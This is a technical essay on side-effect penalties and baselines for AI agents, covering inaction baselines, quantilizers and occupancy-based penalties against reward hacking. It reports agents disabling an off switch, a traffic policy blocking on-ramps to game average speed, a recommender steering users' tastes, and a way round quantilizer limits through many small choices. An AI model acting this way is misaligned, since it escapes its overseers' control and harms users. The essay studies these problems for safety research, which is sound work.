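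Rollouts make the agent account for a delayed effect when it sets that effect in motion, but they don't give it a reason to prevent the effect later. In an example from Krakovna and her co-authors, an agent has to go to the shop and opens the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind may knock over a vase. Suppose the vase has a 0.40 probability of breaking with the door open and 0.01 with it closed, and the description records only the vase at the end of the day. Opening the door then has a penalty of 0.39μ. Once the door is open, doing nothing leaves the probability at 0.40, so closing the door changes it by 0.39 and adds another 0.39μ. An agent that closes the door behind it has a total penalty of 0.78μ, compared with 0.39μ for one that leaves it open. If the penalty is instead measured against the inaction baseline at the end of the day, closing the door brings it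 back to about zero.

Driving produces a more dangerous case. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and once moving, it keeps rolling if the agent does nothing. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along the road. The rollout after accelerating includes the collision, so the agent incurs the penalty for it when it sets off, whether or not it later brakes. The collision is then the default outcome, so braking adds to the penalty and running the red light does not. If the agent were instead compared with a car that never left, it would have a reason to stop.

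Both failures occur because the rollouts use the inaction policy, so the penalty for opening the door includes the consequences of never closing it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and then can't prepare to land during the rollout. They suggest using the agent's current policy in the rollout instead. That would solve the problem with the door. But if the other rollout also uses that policy, a robot that plans to smash the vase in an hour will smash it in both, and comparing them now will show no difference.

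| Baseline | Interference | Offsetting | Delayed effects | Dependence on history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Rewards it | Rewards it if the task itself changes the starting state | Counts them when they appear | Needs only the starting state |
| Inaction since the start | Doesn't reward it, if both sides are forecasts from the start | Rewards it, whether harmful (the vase) or useful (the door) | Counts them when they appear | Needs the starting state and the time elapsed |
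| Inaction for the last step | Doesn't reward it | Discourages it, even when useful | Misses them without rollouts; with rollouts, counts them once and gives no reason to prevent them later | Needs only the previous state |

The last column matters because standard reinforcement learning methods, which train an agent by trial and error, assume that the reward depends only on the latest step. A penalty that depends on elapsed time breaks this assumption unless the designer adds a clock to the state. In the first two rows, the penalty also misses effects that appear after the episode ends, so designers need a rollout from the final state to capture them.

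### Letting the task reward protect the task's effects

Closing the door and breaking the rescued vase are both offsetting, but the agent opened the door as a step towards its task, whereas keeping the vase safe was the purpose of the task. In 2020, Krakovna proposed returning to the baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, allowing all offsetting, and using the task reward to protect what the task was meant to achieve. The designer would reward every state in which the task is complete, not just the moment of completion. If the agent earns ρ for each step in which the vase is safe, and the penalty for the safe vase is μ per step, it keeps the vase whenever ρ is greater than μ. The reward doesn't depend on the door, so the agent still has a reason to close it. Krakovna argued that designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but can reasonably be expected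 to describe what it should achieve.

One of three objections Lindner and colleagues raise is that the states after completion can have harmful side effects, and a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore them. This is a serious problem with total variation, because the penalty can't exceed μ per step, so a ρ above μ outweighs any amount of disruption. The robot would still do better by demolishing the restaurant to save the vase than by doing nothing.

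They also point out that many tasks have no state that counts as complete. A trading system or a heating controller earns its reward gradually, so its designer can't mark a set of finished states for protection. Krakovna's alternative for tasks with rare rewards, restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives one, also needs a clear point of success. Finally, an agent that earns a reward for as long as the task stays complete has a reason to avoid being switched off. In one test in *Penalizing side effects*, agents with the inaction baseline and a penalty that counted only losses of ability, not gains, already disabled an off switch that would have ended the episode early.

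Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved, and sketch another approach for tasks with a definite goal. If the designer has a diagram of what causes what in the environment, it can be used to identify the effects of reaching the goal. The baseline could then be set so that the agent may not undo those effects but may undo anything else. The vase being safe is an effect of taking it off the belt, so the agent may not reverse it. The agent may close the door it opened on the way to the shop, because the open door is a cause of reaching the shop rather than an effect. This approach requires the designer to supply the diagram, and it doesn't yet extend to tasks without a goal state.

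Naiff and Goel describe a compromise that needs no diagram. The agent chooses a plan for the next τ steps and compares it with τ steps of inaction from the current state. If the whole shopping trip fits inside this window, closing the door reduces the penalty. A change made last year is already part of the current state, so the agent has no reason to reverse it. The compromise still allows harmful offsetting within the window and misses effects that appear later.

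### An agent that disagrees with its later self

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. This is a weakness because anyone who can offer such restrictions can demand reward from the agent in exchange. Armstrong argued in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) that the last-step baseline makes an agent time-inconsistent, using the example of a robot on a grid with two buttons.

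The robot earns r the first time it stands on the blue button. The penalty comes from attainable utility preservation with a single extra goal, which gives a reward of p for standing on the red button. With a discount factor γ, a robot n steps from the red button could earn pγⁿ under this extra goal. Moving one step closer raises that amount to pγⁿ⁻¹, so the penalty for the step is p(γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ). Most of the terms cancel when we add the penalties along a route, so the total depends only on the robot's nearest and farthest distances from the red button.

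The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one. A detour of 46 steps stays at least seven steps from the red button, but goes as far as 30 steps from it. Suppose γ = 0.8, r = 2 and p = 1.

| Choice | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | rγ⁸ = 0.34 | 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) = 0.60 | −0.27 |
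| Detour | rγ⁴⁶ ≈ 0 | 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) = 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Give up moving south, then take the direct route | rγ⁸ = 0.34 | pγ⁷ = 0.21 | 0.13 |

The red button lies to the south. If the robot can permanently prevent itself from moving south, it loses access to the red button and incurs one penalty for that loss. After that, no step changes the reward it could get from the red button, so it can walk straight to the blue button without further penalty. Without this option, its best choice is to stay still. The robot would therefore accept a penalty to restrict itself, even though it would never have chosen to press the red button.

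The same argument works when the baseline is the starting state or doing nothing. In both cases, the imaginary robot stays seven steps from the red button, so a real robot three steps away has a penalty of p(γ³ − γ⁷), or 0.30. The penalty would disappear if the real robot could make sure that it needed at least seven turns to reach the red button from anywhere. A commenter on the post thought such restrictions might sometimes be welcome, since an agent could accept a narrow, specialised gain in power instead of a general one.

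The inconsistency arises because the penalty in attainable utility preservation includes the best score the agent could achieve, which depends on the actions available to it. A comparison of state probabilities under the inaction policy has no such term. Giving up the move south changes neither rollout, because neither uses that move. The problem could return if the rollouts followed a policy chosen from the agent's available actions, but for the measures described so far, Armstrong's example is not a reason to avoid comparing probabilities.

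### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines assume that an agent can safely stop. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is true of a cleaning robot but not of a system driving a car on a motorway, where letting go of the controls will probably cause a crash. The last-step baseline compares every action on the journey with letting go at that moment. *Penalizing side effects* gives the example of an agent that spills coffee in a car on a winding road. The penalty compares a rollout in which the agent spills the coffee and then stops steering with one in which it only stops steering. Both end in a crash with coffee all over the car, so the spill adds almost nothing to the penalty.

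Starting the comparison earlier helps only if the starting state was safe. A car that began the day parked would still be parked if the agent had done nothing. But if the system took over from a human driver at full speed, the inaction baseline includes a crash in the first minute. An hour later, a system that has driven perfectly is still penalized because the car hasn't crashed. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a default policy that experts know to be safe, though writing one takes time and isn't always possible.

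Doing nothing can also leave a bad situation as it is, even when it causes no harm. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, built a grid world from the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. They gave the agent a "do nothing" action and used the last-step baseline, so that no effect counts twice and inaction always has a penalty of zero. In one layout, a vat with a person inside blocked the shortest path to the goal. An agent without any penalty smashed the vat to get through, which rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty, it rescued the person in 0.3%. Adding a separate term that estimated the trapped person's interests raised this to 99.8%. The impact penalty worked as intended in each case, since it compared outcomes with the world where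 the agent did nothing, in which the vat was intact and the person trapped.

### What "do nothing" means for a software agent

In a grid world, the designer can add an action that leaves the agent where it is. A language model that operates software produces text at every step, and it's less obvious which text amounts to doing nothing. Naiff and Goel mention an empty string, but an empty reply to a waiting customer has consequences, and the surrounding program may respond by retrying or reporting an error. Random actions can't stand in for doing nothing either, because, as Marklund and colleagues note, an agent that acts at random changes very little in Minecraft but could do great damage in other environments. Their own baseline, a world where nobody deploys an agent, doesn't require choosing an action that counts as doing nothing, but it also doesn't provide an alternative to the next step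 of an agent that is already running.

The most concrete proposals come from insurance. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a system that charges for each action with outside effects before the agent carries it out. The charge, called a toll, is

toll(a) = risk(loss if the agent does a) − risk(loss if it does a⁰)

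where a⁰ is a safe default and the same fixed policy continues after both. This is the last-step comparison with rollouts, but with financial loss in place of the probabilities of states. The safe default differs from one action to another. It is the option that keeps the same intent while committing the operator to as little as possible. For sending an email it is saving a draft, for a trade it is a simulated trade, and for deleting a database table it is recording the proposal without carrying it out.

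The contract names these defaults in advance, so the operator can't choose one after seeing the toll. Suppose deleting a table has a risk of 100 and the default, recording the proposal, has a risk of 1. The toll is the difference, 99. An operator who could choose the default afterwards might claim it was deleting most of the rows, which has a risk of 90, and reduce the toll to 10. An impact score has the same weakness if a developer can decide what "doing nothing" meant after seeing the results.

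When an action lowers the risk, the toll would be negative, but Chen sets it to zero. Closing the open door would therefore no longer incur a second toll, but it wouldn't offset the first one either, so the agent would still have no reason to go back and close it.

Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026) sets the defaults in a fixed table of seven classes of software action. An action's class depends on the tool's formal specification, such as whether it moves money or binds an outside party, and not on how the model describes the action. For changes to existing records, the default is a dry run that shows what would change. Destructive operations are recorded as proposals, large payments are drafted for human approval, and commitments to outside parties are passed to a human. For reading data, adding records and making small payments, the default is the action itself, so the toll is always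 zero. These actions therefore count as harmless by definition. Even a thousand payments just below the limit would count as harmless, unless another rule in the contract adds them up.

Some of these defaults also lead to the action they replace. If a reviewer approves 95% of drafted payments, the total variation distance between paying and only drafting is a twentieth of the distance between paying and not paying at all. The reviewer dilutes the measured impact just as a replacement AI does in the never-switched-on baseline.

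Agents also fail to act by accident. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers output that the software can't read, such as a badly formatted command. In one set of tests, about 36% of the output from the model Kimi-K2.5 was invalid, by far the highest rate of any model tested. Since an invalid command never runs, a contract that counted it as a free safe default would make an unreliable model look cautious. Let V be the value of a successful step to the operator, c the average toll and F the operator's cost when a step fails. If a fraction f of steps fail, the operator's average gain is

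(1 − f)(V − c) − fF

The operator's expected payoff rises with the failure rate f whenever the toll c is greater than V + F, where V is the value of a successful step and F is the cost of a failed one. With a toll of 10, a value of 6 and a failure cost of 1, each failed step leaves the operator 3 better off than a successful one. Chen proposes sending such failures to a human and charging a fee for each. A fee of 3 would cancel the advantage in this example. A fee equal to the average toll is enough whenever V + F isn't negative, so the insurer doesn't need to know the operator's private costs.

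## Comparing with a trusted policy

A car on a motorway can't safely do nothing, and Chen's contracts avoid that problem by naming a safe alternative for each kind of action. A more general solution is to take a whole policy that people already trust, such as ordinary human driving, and compare the AI's future with the one this base policy would have produced. Under the base policy, the car stays in its lane, brakes at red lights and reaches its destination, so completing the journey no longer counts as a deviation.

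For the robot with the box, the base policy could be a human porter. The porter's probabilities below are invented, like the others.

| Outcome | Porter (baseline) | Careful plan | Hasty plan | Robot idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no delivery, vase intact | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| B: box delivered, vase intact | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| C: box delivered, vase broken | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
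| D: no delivery, vase broken | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Total variation from the porter | 0 | 0.025 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

Because the porter also delivers the box, the score now depends mainly on what happens to the vase, rather than on the delivery, which dominated when the baseline was a switched-off robot. Under u − λR, the careful plan now scores higher than the hasty plan, standing idle, or copying the porter exactly for any weight λ between about 0.03 and 0.6. With the switched-off robot as the baseline, no weight made the careful plan the best choice.

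However, the measure counts anything the porter does as having no impact. If porters scrape the wall on every delivery, a robot that also scrapes it has no measured impact, and a robot that avoids the wall is counted as deviating.

### Where a policy spends its time

Researchers who use this baseline usually compare occupancy measures instead of the states at one chosen moment. An occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. For a policy π it is

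m_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ]

The bracketed term is 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. As before, γ is the discount factor. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1, so the result is a probability distribution and every distance described so far applies to it.

Consider a robot that works beside a vase, with only two states, intact and broken, where a broken vase stays broken. At each step the robot knocks the vase over with probability h. The discounted share of time in which the vase is intact is

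(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − h))

Let γ be 0.99. A trusted robot with h = 0.001 spends 91% of its time with an intact vase and 9% with a broken one. A new robot with h = 0.01 spends about 50% of its time in each state. The two robots' action probabilities differ by less than one percentage point at any single step, but the difference recurs at every step and its effect is permanent, so it builds up.

| What is compared | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler (nats) | Chi-squared |
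|---|---|---|---|
| Actions while the vase is intact | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| Share of time in the two states | 0.41 | 0.55 | 2.02 |

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides how much insulin to give. One policy stayed close to the base policy's actions, giving slightly less insulin at each step, but the patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

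An occupancy measure discards some information. A robot that smashes the vase at the start of half its runs and never repairs it has the same state occupancy as one that smashes the vase at the start of every run and repairs it after half of the discounted time.

### A guarantee for imperfect objectives

Laidlaw and colleagues developed their method to prevent reward hacking, not to limit side effects. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote down (the proxy) but badly on what they really wanted (the true reward). The method has the same mathematical form as an impact penalty, because it subtracts from the proxy reward a weighted measure of divergence from a baseline. But it penalizes divergence only to protect the true reward, so it isn't meant to prevent changes that don't affect that reward.

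One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. A system trained only to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

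The proxy was reasonable for ordinary driving but failed once the system stopped driving that way. In the definitions based on this idea, a proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, greater than zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking means that a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

To state the main theorem, let J(π) be a policy's discounted average reward, and let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the base policy's states and actions. The gain of a new policy, in standard deviations, is

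g = (J(π) − J(base)) / σ

There is one such gain for the proxy and one for the true reward. Theorem 5.1 is then

g_true ≥ (1/r) · [ g_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²(m_π ‖ m_base)) ]

The left side is what the designers care about but can't measure. On the right, g_proxy is the improvement they can observe, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The factor 1 − r² is the fraction of the variation in true reward that the proxy leaves unexplained. The penalty disappears for a perfect proxy, which has r = 1, and the same divergence lowers the guarantee more when the proxy is worse.

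Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

The theorem requires that the new policy take an action in a state only if the base policy sometimes takes it there. Without this condition the divergence would be infinite, as it was for outcomes that are impossible in the baseline. The condition also matters in practice because the correlation between the proxy and the true reward describes only the situations that the base policy encounters, so the proxy could be wrong by any amount elsewhere. The condition rules out harmful new behaviors, such as parking cars on an on-ramp forever, but it also rules out beneficial ones.

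Multiplying the bound by a constant gives an objective that a system can be trained on:

maximise J_proxy(π) − λ · √χ²(m_π ‖ m_base), with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

The base policy has zero gain and zero divergence. Any policy that scores at least as well on the objective therefore earns at least as much true reward, provided that r and the divergence are known exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement over the base policy is hard to guarantee in general, although designers can check whether the right side of the bound is above zero.

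They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee. This matters for language models, which developers commonly train by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward learned from people's judgments of the model's answers. The standard penalty in RLHF is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old models' probabilities for a response. When a chatbot gives a single reply, that reply is the whole episode, so the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent. When an agent uses tools over many steps, small changes at each step can accumulate, as they can with the insulin controller.

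### Estimating the penalty

Nobody can list the occupancy of every state in a realistic environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell whether a state-action pair came from the new policy or from the base policy. Training minimises

E_new[ ln(1 + e^(−d)) ] + E_base[ ln(1 + e^d) ]

where d is the network's output for a pair. A fully trained network outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, so e^d is the ratio itself. The average of e^d − 1 over the new policy's own pairs then gives the chi-squared divergence.

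The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between two stages. It runs both policies and updates the discriminator, and then it trains the new policy for a while on an adjusted reward:

proxy reward − (λ / √χ²) · e^d

In the two-state example, the new robot spends 5.5 times as much time with a broken vase as the trusted one, and 0.55 times as much with an intact vase. χ² is 2.02, so the adjusted reward subtracts 3.9λ at each step with a broken vase and 0.39λ at each step with an intact one. As the robot learns to avoid breaking the vase, the ratios move towards 1 and the discriminator has to relearn them.

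### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic, glucose control, pandemic policy, RLHF and a small grid world. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. In the glucose simulator, the proxy prioritizes the price of insulin over the patient's health. For RLHF, a large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller, less robust one served as the proxy. In the grid world, a robot earns true reward for watering tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.

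They trained each version with five random seeds and several penalty weights. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) at the best weight, using chi-squared for the penalties.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Grid world | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
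| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Penalty on state occupancy | −2.18 | −54.7 | −10.68 | 9.07 | – |
| Penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 | – |

Without a penalty, every system did much worse than its base policy. In glucose control, the action penalty prevented this large drop in performance but left patients slightly worse off than the base policy did. The state-action occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a system trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it closed only 11%, so a system can avoid reward hacking and still miss most of the possible benefit.

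The traffic result is less favourable to impact measures, which usually compare states rather than actions. With state occupancy alone, the median was −2.18, hardly better than the base policy and clearly worse than the −1.29 from the action penalty. The Kullback–Leibler version had a better median, −1.34, but a standard deviation of 22.6 across seeds, so at least one run performed very badly. The theorem covers state occupancy only if the reward doesn't depend on the action. That may explain the poor result, since a later description of the simulator's true reward includes a term for acceleration.

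The comparison also assumes somebody can pick the best weight. Laidlaw and colleagues chose it using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the fact that many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula, which gives a new bound:

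g_true ≥ r · g_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g_proxy²)

The penalty now leaves out the part of the divergence that the policy needed to raise the proxy, since a proxy gain of g_proxy requires a χ² of at least g_proxy². In the earlier example, with r = 0.8 and a gain of 1, the guarantee is 0.20 instead of 0.19 when χ² is 2, and 0.80 instead of 0.50 when χ² is 1, its smallest possible value.

Both bounds reach zero at the same point, where g_proxy equals √(1 − r²) · √χ². The new formula therefore guarantees a larger improvement, but only for policies that the old one already covered. For r = 0.8, a policy has to achieve at least 60% of the largest proxy gain possible at its level of divergence. For r = 0.3, the value that Liu and colleagues selected for traffic, it has to achieve 95%.

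They trained policies in the same five environments, again with five seeds. Their method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and stayed competitive on the true reward. They also found that ORPO's policies visited some state-action pairs that the base policy never visits, which the theorem rules out. The discriminator's output should become enormous at those pairs and drive the policy away, but ORPO updated the discriminator too few times between policy changes for its estimates to keep up. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case results.

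Unvisited pairs are still a problem. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator detected none, and Liu and colleagues suspect it may have failed to recognise rare events. Their worst-case scores also exclude any run that reached an unvisited pair, because the worst possible reward there has no lower limit. More data helps only slowly, because their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it can take 16 times as many samples.

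A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst-case weights then show the designer which features the policy is most likely to sacrifice. This version did best when its list of features was right and did worse when the list left out features of the true reward. Armstrong and Levinstein tried to overcome this difficulty with billions of variables.

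### Whether any weight permits the intended policy

A penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking may also stop the behaviour that the designer wants. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any penalty weight stops the hacking but still allows the wanted behaviour. They trained three agents in each of four grid worlds. The reference agent learned in a safe version of the environment, without the exploit, and then stopped learning. The hacking agent learned from the flawed reward, and the intended agent from the true one.

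In one of these worlds, Rocks and Diamonds, an agent earns 1 point per step for each delivered diamond and loses 1 for each rock. A switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10 points, although the designer still wants diamonds. With a useful penalty, the intended agent must rank above both the hacking agent, which collects more observed reward, and the reference agent, which receives no penalty.

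Let J be the observed reward and D the divergence from the reference agent. The intended agent beats the reference agent if

λ < (J_intended − J_reference) / D_intended

and, where the hacking agent is further from the reference than the intended one, the intended agent beats the hacking agent if

λ > (J_hacking − J_intended) / (D_hacking − D_intended)

Suppose the observed rewards are 10 for the reference agent, 14 for the intended agent and 30 for the hacking agent. If the divergences are 2 for the intended agent and 12 for the hacking agent, any λ between 1.6 and 2 works. If the hacking agent's divergence is only 3, no λ works, because it would have to be both below 2 and above 16.

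Opryshko and colleagues estimated these quantities for ten random seeds and counted the seeds for which a suitable weight existed. They turned each agent's estimates of the value of its actions into a policy in two ways. A softmax policy can choose any action but chooses higher-valued ones more often. An epsilon-greedy policy takes the highest-valued action 95% of the time and acts at random the other 5%.

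| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, Kullback–Leibler | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, Kullback–Leibler | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In most cases no penalty weight worked, even with full knowledge of the true reward. This is a serious problem for penalties based on distance from a trusted policy, because the divergence was often not much larger for the exploit than for the legitimate improvement.

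However, the test is stricter than Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only a policy that does no worse than the base policy. The results don't contradict that guarantee. The test also ranks three finished policies rather than training one with the penalty, and training might find a fourth that improves on the reference agent without using the exploit. Still, the results make it doubtful that such a penalty allows the best legitimate behaviour when that behaviour differs a lot from the base policy's.

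Opryshko and colleagues' own method needs no reference policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave after training with and without it. It discards the experience if, by its current estimates, training with it would lead to worse behavior. In all the tests, the agent came close to the performance of one trained on the true reward. However, the method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and in most of the tests the agent could use the environment's true rules to make its predictions.

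### Capping probabilities instead of penalising them

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any outcome can become than it is under the baseline, so the designer doesn't have to search for a weight. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the AI starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. To approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1, a designer could draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them all, and choose one at random from the best 100.

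The chosen action comes from a set with a total base probability of q, so the AI makes each action in the set 1/q times as likely as before and gives the rest zero probability:

P(a) ≤ P_base(a) / q

The same limit applies to any outcome of the action. If a person would cause a particular disaster with probability one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it with probability at most one in 100,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer with probability at most one in 10,000. For any cost function, the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, so the designer doesn't have to know what could go wrong. Taylor proved that no other rule with this property achieves higher expected utility.

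The ratio of the quantilizer's probability for an action to the trusted policy's never exceeds 1/q. For q = 0.1, this keeps chi-squared at or below 9 and Kullback–Leibler at or below 2.3 nats. Total variation can still be as high as 0.9, because the quantilizer may exclude actions that make up 90% of what a person would ordinarily do. It can change the future a great deal, but only by making fairly ordinary actions more common.

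MIRI gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer. The AI could lower cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. An AI that maximises a badly written objective might do this, but a quantilizer is unlikely to, because hardly any person would. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a second AI to maximise the objective if the base distribution makes that rare.

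The limit is weaker when the AI makes many decisions. If it applies the rule separately to each of two choices with q = 1/8, a harmful pair of actions can become 64 times as likely, instead of 8 times. For example, suppose the AI names two numbers between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform, and utility is their sum. Choosing the pair together from the best eighth gives an average sum of 1.67. Choosing each number from its own best eighth raises the average to 1.88, but also raises the limit from 8 times to 64.

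This protection can disappear over a long series of decisions. For example, a trading AI might buy or sell one share every minute, where each option has a base probability of one half. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI could write the code for a dangerous AI this way without making any choice more than twice as likely as it is under the baseline. Penalties on action probabilities have the same fault, and comparing whole courses of action is the remedy for both. But a quantilizer that chooses among complete plans can consider only a tiny share of them, because good long plans are extremely rare in the base distribution.

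Limiting expected harm to 1/q times the baseline's also gives little protection if the baseline's is high. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. When people take these actions, the large gains and losses may roughly cancel, but a quantilizer with a flawed utility function could multiply the losses by up to 1/q without keeping the gains. According to *When to use quantilization*, the method is worthwhile only if some fairly common actions are much better than the average one. Otherwise, it is best to imitate the base distribution.

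### Which policy to trust

A recommender system, which decides what to show people online, has no obvious trusted policy to compare it with. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies how such a system changes what its users like. Training a system to maximise long-term engagement rewards it for steering people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

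Carroll and colleagues compare users' preferences with two baselines. The first is a starting-state baseline, the preferences users had at the start. The second is the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the shifts under this random recommender natural preference shifts, and treat them as an approximation to what would happen with no recommender. They regard random recommendations as free of any aim to influence the user, but not as good recommendations.

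Their measure of distance is expressed in engagement and isn't a divergence between probabilities. Let xₜ be the item that a user picks at time t, described as a list of numbers, and uₜ the user's preferences in the same form, so that xₜ · uₜ is the engagement. The distance is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ(recommender) − xₜ · uₜ(baseline) ]

If a video is worth 0.9 to a user with the tastes the system has given her, and would otherwise have been worth 0.2, the video adds 0.7. In training, the system is rewarded for engagement as judged by the user's current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally.

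The tests used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Most users began near 130 degrees. The researchers made the choices of users at 270 degrees more predictable, so those users were easier to satisfy. The table shows total engagement measured against each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
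| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system drove users to one region of the circle, where they enjoyed items they would previously have found worthless. The penalty prevented most of this, but it reduced engagement by 30%.

A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from users' past choices. A penalised system trained on this model did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves. However, the model's estimate for the harmful system was too optimistic, with the three scores summing to 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the systems correctly, but a limit on the estimated score could have allowed the harmful one.

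The choice of baseline also involves a judgment about which changes are acceptable. A system that held users to their initial tastes would interfere by stopping them from developing new ones, which Carroll and colleagues say they don't want. Random recommendations avoid this, but they also influence users. In the simulation, they moved users' tastes away from where they started, in the opposite direction from the engagement-driven systems.

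Marklund and colleagues object more generally to measuring harm against a base policy, because the designer is free to choose it. If the base policy is an excellent surgeon, an AI that does slightly worse may still save many lives. A single reference point also provides no scale, so the definition of reward hacking doesn't distinguish an AI that falls just short of the base policy from one that causes a disaster.

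Another baseline, proposed by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, applies to systems that can hand any decision to a person. It compares the AI with one that always does so. Kosoy's proposal concerns how well the AI performs, but an impact measure could use the same baseline and compare the AI's future with one in which a person made every decision. The AI is switched on in both futures, so the effects of people knowing that it is running cancel out, which they don't when the baseline is an AI that was never switched on. The designer also doesn't have to decide what "do nothing" means for a system that is already at work.

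This baseline is least suitable for tasks that people can't do themselves. Suppose researchers on their own would find a certain drug with probability one in a million, and an AI would find it with probability one half. That outcome alone adds about 250,000 to the chi-squared divergence. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise the chance of finding the drug to at most one in 100,000.

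## Setting the penalty weight and permitting the intended effect

A trusted policy is a useful baseline only for tasks that somebody can already do. In other tasks, the intended effect itself counts as impact. The designer then needs a penalty weight low enough for the AI to accept that effect but high enough for it to refuse anything worse, and such a weight may not exist.

With total variation over all four outcomes, no weight makes the robot choose the careful plan, because μ would have to be both above 1 and below about 0.999. If the measure covers only the vase, the careful and hasty plans have impacts of 0.01 and 0.39. They deliver the box with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.98, against 0.021 for standing idle, so the careful plan is the best choice if

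μ > (0.98 − 0.97) / (0.39 − 0.01) ≈ 0.026

μ < (0.97 − 0.021) / 0.01 ≈ 95

The upper limit is now about 3,600 times the lower one, but only a designer who already suspected that the vase was at risk would have chosen this measure. Opryshko and colleagues ran a similar check in four grid worlds and found no suitable weight in most cases.

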